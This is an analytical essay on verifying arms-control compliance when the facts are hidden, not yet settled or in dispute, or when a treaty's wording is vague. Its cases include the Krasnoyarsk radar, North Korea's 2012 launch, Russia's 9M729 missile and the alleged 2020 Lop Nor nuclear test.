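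Suppose a government must announce a verdict before a tribunal with all the facts rules, and it chooses whichever verdict is more likely to be right. The act is 80 per cent likely to have occurred, and the tribunal is 60 per cent likely to read the rule as prohibiting it. Without new information, the government would announce compliance, and the tribunal would disagree 48 per cent of the time. With perfect sensors, the government would announce a violation whenever the act had occurred, and the tribunal would overrule it in 40 per cent of those cases, or 32 per cent of all cases. If the parties settled the rule but left the sensors alone, the tribunal would overrule the government in only 12 per cent of cases. Clarifying the rule would prevent more errors here because the rule is more doubtful than the event. If the two probabilities were swapped, perfect sensors would prevent more.

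Sensors are still useful in the original example. There is a 20 per cent chance that the act never happened, and in that case perfect sensing clears the accused state, whatever the treaty means. A government can therefore avoid a long legal argument by first checking whether the act happened.

Sensor data can also settle cases that the rule clearly covers or clearly doesn't. If early reports say only that a radar is somewhere between 100 and 700 kilometres inside the border, a precise location may turn a doubtful case into an obvious one, because almost nobody would call a radar at 700 kilometres peripheral. The 60 per cent figure is the support for prohibiting one particular act. It is a ceiling only once the sensors have established exactly what was done and competent lawyers disagree about whether that act is prohibited.

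### Hidden boundaries, right answers and state practice

Timothy Williamson would reject premise 3 as it stands. In *Vagueness* (1994), he argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, there is one particular grain whose removal means the sand is no longer a heap. The boundary depends on how people use the word, and slightly different usage would have moved it without anyone noticing. Someone who guessed its position correctly therefore still wouldn't know it. On this view, the periphery of the Soviet Union ended at an exact distance from the border.

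If Williamson is right, the facts about how people use "periphery" do fix its meaning, so premise 3 should say that the facts sensors report do not always *reveal* what the rule means. The conclusion still follows, because a satellite can measure a radar's distance from the border to the metre without showing how many metres are too many. The 60 per cent would then be the probability of a definite but unknown fact, whereas if there is no such fact, it can only be a forecast of what a tribunal would do or a summary of the arguments.

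Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard legal questions nearly always have a right answer, which follows from the interpretation that best fits and justifies the community's legal history. He imagined a judge called Hercules who had unlimited time and ability to find it. If Dworkin was right, lawyers put the figure at 60 per cent because their time and ability are limited, and better arguments could move it close to zero or 100. Those arguments would draw on statutes, past decisions and political principles, so more informative satellite data would not help settle what the law means.

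His claim is also less convincing for arms control than for the domestic law he mainly had in mind. American judges have two centuries of decisions to fit together and at least some shared principles. The ABM Treaty had two parties with opposed political systems, and no court had ruled on it.

The law of treaties raises a harder objection, because under it observation can help establish what a treaty means. Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must begin with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. Suppose two states each build early-warning radars 150 kilometres inside their borders for twenty years, and neither objects. Satellites would have recorded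 every radar, and that record would be good evidence that both states regard 150 kilometres as peripheral.

Perfect sensing of the disputed act cannot raise the probability of a violation above 60 per cent, but evidence of how the parties have treated similar acts can change that ceiling. The ceiling could fall if they tolerated such acts, or rise if each dismantled similar radars when the other complained.

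The exception is narrower than it looks, because a photograph shows what one state built but not whether the other accepted it. A government that says nothing about the radar may have accepted it, missed it, or kept quiet to protect an intelligence source. Its diplomatic correspondence would be better evidence of acceptance than any number of photographs. The exception also doesn't cover an act that nobody has tried before, because no practice exists for it.

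Governments can also agree on a meaning directly, as Washington and Moscow did in 2007 under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. Russia had flight-tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type and required new types to differ substantially from old ones. Podvig and Woolf write that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation. The parties agreed instead to tell the missiles apart by distinctive markings on the launcher and a red-painted box on the RS-24's container. Even a perfect sensor would have shown two essentially identical missiles, one with a red box, and the box distinguished them as separate types only because the parties had agreed that it would.

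### North Korea's satellite launch

The promise that North Korea allegedly broke in April 2012 came out of talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 February between the American envoy Glyn Davies and North Korea's Kim Gye Gwan. On 29 February, each government announced the result in its own statement. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and the United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid. Officials called it the Leap Day deal. But the nuclear nonproliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis wrote in *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the negotiators had not drafted an agreed text.

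The two statements differed on what North Korea would suspend at Yongbyon. Washington's referred to "nuclear activities", while Pyongyang's mentioned only uranium enrichment and left out the reactor there, which could produce plutonium. When reporters asked about this, State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland said the administration saw no real difference. But both statements referred to a moratorium on "long-range missile launches", and this shared phrase caused the dispute.

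On 16 March, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. According to Arms Control Today's *N. Korean Launch Plan Puts Deal at Risk* (2012), Nuland replied that American negotiators had made clear any satellite launch would be a deal-breaker. The American negotiator later said the same in the Council of American Ambassadors' *North Korea's New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test*. North Korea answered that it had told the Americans throughout the talks a missile moratorium did not cover satellites.

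Both readings had some support. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much the same technology as a long-range missile, so a moratorium that allowed satellite launches would have let North Korea keep testing the technology the United States wanted it to stop testing. But diplomats had used broader wording before. Hudson Institute's *Unpacking the DPRK-U.S. Leap Day Agreement* (2012) notes that UN Security Council Resolution 1874, which the Obama administration itself drafted in 2009, prohibited "any launch using ballistic missile technology". On 27 March, North Korea pointed out that the Leap Day statements had no such wording. Lewis also noticed that the North Korean statement lacked the phrase "of any kind", which had appeared in agreed language on missile launches in 1999.

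An observer at the Beijing talks would know whether both sides had said what they claimed to have said. If they had, the observer would have heard the Americans explain that satellites were covered and the North Koreans explain that they were not. As Lewis puts it, telling North Korea something is not the same as North Korea agreeing to it. The Americans also called a launch a "deal-breaker", but this does not establish what North Korea had promised, because a government can warn that it will walk away over something the deal permits.

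From the public evidence, the observer could not say that the launch broke the Leap Day promise, because the two governments interpreted the same phrase differently. The Hudson Institute article doubts that there was any agreement about missile technology. Though it treats North Korea's distinction between satellites and missiles as silly, it blames American diplomats for accepting wording that left room for it.

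Better tracking could have shown whether the rocket's flight path suited a satellite. That would have mattered under the North Korean reading of the promise, which allowed satellite launches but not a warhead test disguised as one. It made no difference under the American reading, because a satellite launch would also have broken the promise. Kim (2012) reports in *N. Korea Launches Rocket, Kills U.S. Deal* that the rocket failed anyway and broke into about 20 pieces over the Yellow Sea.

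The same launch raised no such doubt under the Security Council's resolutions. Three days later, the Council condemned it as a serious violation and said the same applied to any launch using ballistic missile technology, "even if characterized as a satellite launch" (United Nations, 2012). North Korea rejected the resolutions themselves within a day, according to Snyder (2012) in *Tough UN Presidential Statement and North Korea's Defiant Response*. It did not dispute that the wording covered its rocket. The clear wording removed doubt that North Korea was in violation, but did not make it more willing to comply.

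Pyongyang may have been sincere about the Leap Day promise or may simply have found a convenient phrase. Brookings' *North Korea There They Go Again* suggests that North Korea had perhaps persuaded itself that Washington wanted a missile freeze badly enough to accept its reading. It had at least taken the position publicly before the deal, when its news agency defended "the DPRK's peaceful satellite launch" against American objections in November 2011. North Korean records from the talks might one day show that Kim Gye Gwan accepted the American reading, in which case the dispute was about a missing fact.

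### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Some internal records from the Krasnoyarsk dispute are now public, and they make the Soviet case look much weaker than North Korea's. The Siberian radar was a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. Such radars took years to build and could guide a nationwide missile defence. Article VI of the ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the country and face outward, where they could detect incoming missiles but could not easily help to shoot them down over the interior.

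The treaty put some limits on large radars built for other purposes, although *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) says it did not. Agreed Statement F, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, limited the "potential" of phased-array radars to three million. Potential is average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres, so a 100-kilowatt radar with a 30-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. But the statement exempted radars that tracked objects in space, so a powerful radar in the middle of Siberia could be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve such radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet Union had refused both.

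American intelligence found the radar in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction began. The receiver building would stand about 80 metres high. The site was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), it faced across about 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. By April 1987, *Jane's Defence Weekly* had published a commercial satellite photograph of it.

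One of Moscow's two defences was that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a factual claim about its purpose. Satellite photographs could test that claim only indirectly, by showing the radar's design, location and orientation, all of which were poorly suited to the job. The first American compliance report on the radar, in January 1984, found that it "almost certainly" broke the treaty. With better evidence, the next report, in February 1985, dropped the qualification, and Soviet representatives eventually conceded in the treaty's commission that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space.

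The suggestion that Krasnoyarsk lay on the Soviet "periphery" was a claim about what the rule meant. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a radar 100 or 150 kilometres from the border was on the periphery, but hardly about one more than 700 kilometres away. Even a generous definition of the periphery would not have made the radar compliant, because the treaty also required it to face outward, and it faced inward across Siberia.

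In an internal note of 24 December, Katayev (1986), who worked in the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that building the Krasnoyarsk radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced into Soviet territory. Koch and colleagues report that most former Soviet officials describe the radar as an early-warning station originally meant for Norilsk, in the far north, where it would have complied with the treaty. Building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive, so planners moved it south to Krasnoyarsk. By these accounts, they knew that the new site broke the treaty and expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality.

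On 23 October 1989, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He added that it had taken the leadership some time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, finds this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum about the radar two years earlier. The memorandum, translated by the National Security Archive as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, puts "violations" in quotation marks, contains no admission, and suggests concessions that Moscow might offer to end the quarrel. It shows that Shevardnadze knew the American case in detail, but it does not show that he privately accepted it.

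Katayev's note is better evidence than the speech. By 1989, the Soviet leadership wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons, and American officials had reportedly warned that the radar was an obstacle to it. Moscow therefore had a reason to admit a violation even if it disagreed with the American reading. Katayev was writing for his superiors, so he had no need to please the Americans.

Under the complete-facts test, the Krasnoyarsk radar was therefore clearly a violation. An observer who had read the Soviet files would have known that the radar was for early warning, that it was deep inside the country, and that it faced the wrong way. The treaty's wording was unclear in borderline cases, but this was not one of them. After it was caught, the Soviet government defended itself by claiming that the term "periphery" was unclear.

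The radar dispute also included a harder question about the rule, which Moscow raised over two American radars. The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, both outside American territory, with large phased-array ones. Washington said it was modernising installations older than the treaty, which restricted only radars deployed "in the future". Moscow said these were new radars in forbidden places. Both governments knew where the radars were, what they were for and what had stood there before. Unless the negotiating record had settled whether a new radar on an old site was a new deployment, complete facts about the radars would not have answered the question. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit.

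There was also some doubt about when a radar under construction becomes a violation. The treaty limited what each side could "deploy", and the Krasnoyarsk radar never went into operation. Soviet delegates argued that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. Three members of the US Congress who visited the site in 1987 also thought the radar was too far from completion to count as a violation. Koch and colleagues reply that this contradicts the treaty's negotiating record. Large radars took five to seven years to build, and American negotiators had relied on those years as warning time. That time would already have run out if a radar became a violation only when it was switched on.

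## Events that are not settled when they are observed

The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years from June 1988 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. In June 1990, inspectors could count the missiles that remained and watch crews burn, crush or blow up others. Although the deadline was clear, inspectors could only forecast whether the Soviet Union would meet it, because crews had not yet destroyed the last missiles and Moscow could still have ordered them to stop.

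Whether the Soviet Union would meet the deadline was therefore an undetermined event, because the facts up to that point did not settle the answer. A secret store of missiles would have been a hidden event, because it would have existed whether or not any inspector knew about it, and a thorough enough search would have found it. The rule itself would have been unclear if the treaty had told each side to "disable" its missiles without saying how. Lawyers could then have examined a missile with a hole drilled through its casing and disagreed about whether it was disabled.

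The observer in the complete-facts test would know about the secret store, but not whether the work would finish on time or whether a drilled missile counted as disabled. By June 1991 the observer would know that the Soviet Union had met the deadline, but would still not know whether a drilled missile counted as disabled.

| Source of the doubt | Would every fact to date settle it? | Would later facts about the act settle it? |
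|---|---|---|
| Hidden event | Yes | Not needed |
| Vague rule | No | No |
| Undetermined event | No | Yes, once they exist |

### The sea battle

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether statements about the future are already true or false. In chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle reasoned that if the statement "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" were already true, the battle would be inevitable, and if it were already false, the battle would be impossible. He thought the battle was neither. On the most common reading, he concluded that the statement is not yet true or false, although it is already true that the battle either will or will not happen.

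Aristotle's point was about truth, not knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* explains. Someone may have no idea whether there was a sea battle yesterday, but yesterday's events still make the statement that there was one true or false. The same holds for a hidden treaty violation, whereas an undetermined violation is like a sea battle tomorrow, which nothing has yet settled.

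The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz revived the debate in the twentieth century by giving such statements a third value, "indeterminate". Awkwardly, this also makes "there either will or will not be a sea battle tomorrow" indeterminate, although it seems certain. A later theory, supervaluationism, avoids this by treating a statement as true now if it is true in every future that is still possible, false if it is false in all of them, and otherwise neither. Every possible future either contains the battle or does not, so the either-or statement is true.

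Supervaluationism fits treaty deadlines well. Suppose a state has 300 missiles left and 12 months to destroy them, but its only destruction site can handle at most 20 a month and there is no time to build another. At least 60 missiles will remain in every possible future, so it is already true that the state will miss the deadline. If the site could handle 40 a month, the outcome would still be open. Inspectors can therefore sometimes establish the outcome before the deadline by showing that no other is possible.

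Other philosophers hold that the statement about tomorrow's battle is already true or false, but deny that this makes the battle inevitable. On their view, if the statement is true today, that is only because the admirals will choose to fight tomorrow, and they are still free not to. The definition of an undetermined event does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that the past and present leave more than one outcome open. The battle meets that definition on this view too.

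For judging compliance, an event is undetermined if no existing record or intention fixes it yet. A determinist would object that the state of the world in June 1990 fixed everything that happened afterwards, so the Soviet Union's success was settled a year early. But the facts that settled it would have included every small physical influence on the minds of Soviet officials, which no file or photograph contains. The observer in the complete-facts test knows records and intentions but cannot calculate the future from physics.

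### Acts still under way

Whether compliance can be judged before an act is finished depends on what the rule prohibits. Under a ban on building large radars inland, the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar was already a violation when American intelligence found it. If the ban covered only operating such radars, there was no violation yet, and nobody could have known whether there would be one. The Soviets argued for waiting until the radar was working, which in effect treated the treaty as a ban on operation alone.

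Sensors are still useful while an act is under way because they show how far it has gone and how fast it is moving. A state with a year left to destroy 300 missiles must average 25 a month. If inspectors see it destroying 30 a month, they can be fairly confident that it will meet the deadline, and if the rate drops to 15, they can ask why while there is still time to catch up. More accurate counting improves the forecast only up to a point, since the state can always speed up or stop. An unfinished AI training run raises the same difficulty under a rule that limits total computation.

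### Uses that nobody has decided

A building can be finished before anyone has decided how it will be used. This matters most where a rule depends on purpose, as in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Article I prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also prohibits weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The Convention therefore allows a laboratory to keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but prohibits a government from producing them by the tonne for bombs.

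A fermenter is a tank for growing microbes. The same tank might produce a vaccine, a bacterial pesticide or an agent for a weapon. Satellites can photograph the building around it. Inspectors can measure the tank, take swabs and perhaps find out what grew in it last week. None of this shows what the tank will grow next month, although a very large tank with unusual containment equipment would be a reason to ask.

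Sometimes the owner has already decided on a prohibited use and is hiding it. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Import records exposed the purpose because Iraq had already acted on its decision.

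An undecided purpose leaves no such traces. Suppose a government buys a fermenter because it wants a vaccine industry, and some ministers like that the plant could have other uses in a crisis. Inspectors could read every file and question every official and find no decision about those uses, because nobody had made one. The files might contain a contingency plan for converting the plant in wartime. That would establish something about the government's intentions, but lawyers might disagree about whether drawing up such a plan counts as developing a weapon.

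Officials may also claim to be undecided when they are not, so inspections remain worthwhile. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the government has secretly decided to make weapons at the plant, a 30 per cent chance that it is undecided, and a 60 per cent chance that it has decided to make only vaccines. Suppose also that governments stick to their decisions and that one in five undecided governments eventually chooses weapons. The probability that the plant will be used for weapons is then 10 per cent plus a fifth of 30 per cent, or 16 per cent.

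Perfect inspectors would find out what the government had decided, if anything. The probability would rise to 100 per cent if they found a secret decision, fall to zero if they found a firm commitment to vaccines, and be 20 per cent if they found that the government was undecided. In that last case, more inspectors would not change the probability until the government made up its mind.

### Telling military from civilian uses

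How much outsiders can learn about how a technology is used also depends on the technology itself. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe technologies with both military and civilian uses along two dimensions. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers produce it, how states deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is more likely to expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

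Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies, dividing some by period to make 29 cases. Long-range rockets are among their best evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. American negotiators wanted to inspect both the space and military programmes, and the Soviet Union refused.

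By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had become easy to tell apart. Space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known surface pads, while the military had moved its missiles into underground silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the easier identification to changes in the rockets themselves.

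A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators often asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, among the banned systems. The Americans promised not to use it as a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. Even if inspectors had searched the shuttle for weapons, they could not have confirmed how it would be used on future missions.

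Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest to reach on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 in this "dead zone". The only agreement they find on any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But the technology has relatively few uses, and many states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each government's own intelligence.

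The pattern supports Vaynman and Volpe's theory, but the evidence is limited. They themselves judged how distinguishable and how integrated each technology was, and there are only five cases. Other causes may also have blocked agreement. Some historians blame the collapse of US-Soviet détente for the failure of the first anti-satellite talks, although Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

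Military and civilian uses can be hard to distinguish because the owner is hiding a military use or has not decided on one. Closer inspection may expose a secret weapons programme inside a vaccine plant. The shuttle's owner, however, could choose a military use later, so the speed of conversion matters more than the closeness of the inspection. That speed determines how long other governments would have to react if the owner changed its mind.

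### Results that someone has to declare

Some results do not exist until an authorised person or body declares them. In *This is not a penalty!*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2020) argues that match officials have "ontological authority", meaning the job of sorting continuous play into separate classes such as goal and no goal. Sometimes the official merely observes which class an event belongs to, as when a cricketer catches or drops the ball. In other cases, such as deciding whether a tackle deserves a penalty, the official has to make a judgment.

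The offside rule in football combines measurement, judgment and declaration. An attacker is in an offside position if, when a team-mate passes the ball, he is nearer the opponents' goal than all but one of their players. He breaks the rule only if he also interferes with play, for example by blocking a defender's view. Even a perfect measurement of everyone's position at the moment of the pass might not show whether he will interfere, because he could chase the ball or stand still. Collins observes that wise referees now let play continue, perhaps until someone scores, and then review the video.

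The video can also miss the exact moment of the pass. At 50 frames a second, that moment may fall between two frames, and a player running at 10 metres a second covers 20 centimetres from one frame to the next. Collins cites a newspaper's calculation that officials had ruled a player 2.4 centimetres offside when the margin of error was 13 centimetres. A faster camera would reduce this detection ambiguity but would not settle whether a player who stood still was interfering with play, which is partly a question about the rule.

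Even if the positions and the rule were both clear, the score would still depend on the referee. Camera footage can show what the decision should be, but a goal counts only if the referee awards it. Referees once had both the power to decide and an unusually good view. Stauff (2022) uses Collins's phrase "epistemological privilege" for the advantage of watching from close by. Referees still make the decision, although television replays now give millions of viewers a better view than theirs.

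A referee can be wrong about a player's conduct, such as whether the attacker was ahead of the defender. But until the referee rules, there is no fact about whether the goal counts, so there is nothing to detect. Keeping the conduct and the official result apart reduces the disagreement with most fans, who would find it absurd that a referee can never be wrong, as this account seems to imply. In *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, Griffioen notes that people who call a baseball umpire's decision mistaken are assuming that a runner is safe or out whatever the umpire says.

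International findings work in much the same way. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. No satellite or inspector could have detected that finding the day before, because the board had not yet made it. The vote did not change what Iran had done, and the board could have misjudged Iran's conduct.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about a *composite event*, one that no single observation reveals. The acts in dispute had already happened by the time the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, but analysts had to combine several observations to see a violation. Someone looking at each observation separately could easily have wrongly concluded that nothing was settled.

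The treaty's ban, which began at a range of 500 kilometres, did not cover missiles for ships, submarines or aircraft. Designers sometimes need to test these missiles on land. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains that the treaty therefore allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on the ground if the country did not intend to base the missile on land.

American officials first explained publicly in November 2018 how Russia had broken the rule. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The long flights would have been lawful for a missile meant for ships, and the short ones for a short-range ground missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance and be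 launched from a truck.

Russia denied that it had tested any ground-launched missile to a prohibited range. Coats said that Russia did not acknowledge the 9M729 until the United States published the missile's Russian designation, and that Russia then claimed its range was within the limit. According to Podvig and Woolf, the United States agreed that the 9M729 had never flown a prohibited distance from its mobile launcher, and Russia apparently insisted that the long flights were of a different missile.

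| Question | Kind of doubt |
|---|---|
| How far did each missile fly, and from which launcher? | Detection |
| Were the missiles in the two sets of tests physically the same? | Detection |
| How much must a designer change a missile before it counts as a different one? | Interpretation |
| How far could the missile fly from its mobile launcher? | Detection, plus interpretation of "range capability" |
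| Where did Russia intend to base the missile during the long flights? | Detection if it had decided; undetermined if it had not |

Most of the dispute was about whether the missiles were the same type. Suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure that a missile flew too far from a fixed launcher, 95 per cent sure that another flew from a mobile launcher, and only 60 per cent sure that the two were the same type. If these judgments are independent, the probability that all three are correct is 54 per cent. Perfect tracking of both flights would raise it only to 60 per cent. Evidence that made analysts 95 per cent sure the types matched would instead raise it to 86 per cent. Such evidence might come from flight data, factory records or close inspection of the missiles.

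Washington seems to have had good evidence of this kind, but outsiders cannot check it. Podvig and Woolf write that the evidence that the missiles were identical was by all indications convincing, but that the United States never gave it to Russia or the public. Washington did share the evidence with some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what Washington said it had told Moscow, including the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Those details would have helped Russia identify the missile but would not have proved to anyone else that both sets of tests used the same missile.

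The treaty's wording mattered less. It defined a cruise missile's range capability as the distance the missile could cover in its "standard design mode" until its fuel ran out, so a short test flight did not make a missile short-range. The definition left room for argument about what a missile's standard mode was. That could have been decisive for a missile with a range of about 500 kilometres, but it would hardly have mattered for one that had flown well beyond that. Agreed rules for deciding when two missiles are the same would have helped if Russia had altered the missile between the tests, but the United States claimed that it had not.

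The early tests are harder to classify because the exception depended on where Russia intended to base the missile. Coats said that the 9M729 was a ground-based missile from the start and that Russia arranged the tests to disguise this. If so, the long flights broke the treaty when they took place. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* quotes a US government report that cited Russia's secrecy and its failure to explain the tests. Both fit a concealed purpose, but they are indirect evidence, since governments are often secretive about lawful weapons too.

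If Russian planners had instead been undecided between ships and trucks when the long flights began, even a spy with access to every file would have found no plan to base the missile on land. The later tests from a mobile launcher would have settled the matter. Either way, by 2015, when the test programme was complete according to Coats, an observer with all the facts would have known where Russia meant to base the missile and whether both sets of tests had used the same missile.

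### Why waiting may not be enough

Many events that are undetermined when observed are settled later. Once the INF deadline had passed, inspectors could see that the missiles were gone. Referees can let an attack finish and then look at the replay. Someone might therefore object that undetermined events need no special treatment, because a government can keep watching and judge compliance once the outcome is known.

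Waiting works if, after a violation becomes clear, there is enough time to notice it and respond before it does harm. The slow construction of a large radar usually leaves enough time, but a fermenter can produce a batch of bacteria within days. If inspectors visit once a month, the owner could change its mind the day after a visit and have several batches ready before they return.

Some owners may also never decide whether to use a plant for weapons. A government can gain influence from a plant that could make weapons without ever making any, and its neighbours may have to plan for the possibility indefinitely. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart, as they expect with AI, states might do better to limit behaviour than capabilities. They concede that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

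Acting early does harm too, because it punishes or restricts a government that has not yet broken the rule and may never do so. Suppose early action would certainly prevent the prohibited use, while waiting would leave no time to prevent it. On a simple comparison of expected harms, early action is worthwhile if the probability of the prohibited use, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm done by acting early. If one undecided government in five would eventually choose weapons, the prohibited use would have to do more than five times as much harm as early action, and four out of five of the governments restricted would never have made a weapon.

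## A case of both kinds of doubt: the 2020 signals near Lop Nor and the nuclear test ban

On 22 June 2020, the ground shook near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. The United States says the cause was a secret nuclear test, and China denies this. The event was over within seconds, so waiting for it to finish cannot settle the dispute. The treaty at issue bans nuclear explosions without defining them, which leaves some room for doubt about the rule as well as the event.

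### The allegation and the replies

A seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, recorded the signal. The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors for checking compliance with the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States did not publicly call the event a nuclear test until more than five years later.

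It did so on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020 (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had hidden them by "decoupling", which means setting off an explosion in an underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves it sends out. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but gave no yield for the 2020 event.

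According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the treaty. In a 2019 report, the State Department had raised only "concerns" about activity at Lop Nor and elsewhere. On 11 February, China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

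The United States released some of its evidence on 17 February. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the event's magnitude at 2.75 and said there was very little possibility that it was anything other than "a singular explosion", as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports. Six days later, he presented what he called new, declassified details in a speech in Geneva, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

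The organisation that runs the monitoring network also issued a statement on 17 February, reporting two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC (CTBTO, 2026). The network can currently identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The organisation said that its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

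Eleven days earlier, its head, Robert Floyd, had said that the network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation announced the two events only later. But the statements are compatible, because a station can record a signal too weak for analysts to identify. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the organisation's reviewed catalogue contains only one event in the wider region that day, at 10:38. Analysts had therefore not entered the 09:18 signals as an event.

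### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions. This produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path, and comparatively weak shear waves, which move it from side to side. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and usually produce much stronger shear waves. Compressional waves travel faster, so the two kinds reach a seismometer at different times and analysts can compare their strengths.

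NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, made this comparison for the Lop Nor signal. Liang quotes its finding that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be after an explosion. But NORSAR added that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when observed from a single station. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

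Having data from only one station is a serious limitation because an earthquake sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others. The station may lie where the compressional waves are strong and the shear waves weak. The rock between the source and the station can also absorb more of one kind of wave than the other. With stations on several sides, analysts can see whether the pattern holds in every direction, as it should for an explosion.

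Suppose that 80 per cent of explosions but only 20 per cent of small earthquakes would produce the observed pattern at a given station. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which should raise an analyst's estimate of the probability of an explosion from, say, 10 per cent to 31 per cent. If five stations recorded the same pattern and their errors were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024, and the estimate would rise from 10 per cent to 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why NORSAR could find the waves consistent with an explosion and still not endorse Yeaw's conclusion.

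The signal's weakness makes the comparison harder, because background noise can hide or distort the shear waves. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, said that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" and that the event could still have been natural.

Seismologists had a much easier case on 27 February 2022, when an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred near the test site. Each additional unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so this event moved the ground about 110 times as much as one of magnitude 2.75 would. Seismologists could compare its waves at several distances across central Asia. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves resembled those of the region's earlier earthquakes more than those of China's past nuclear tests.

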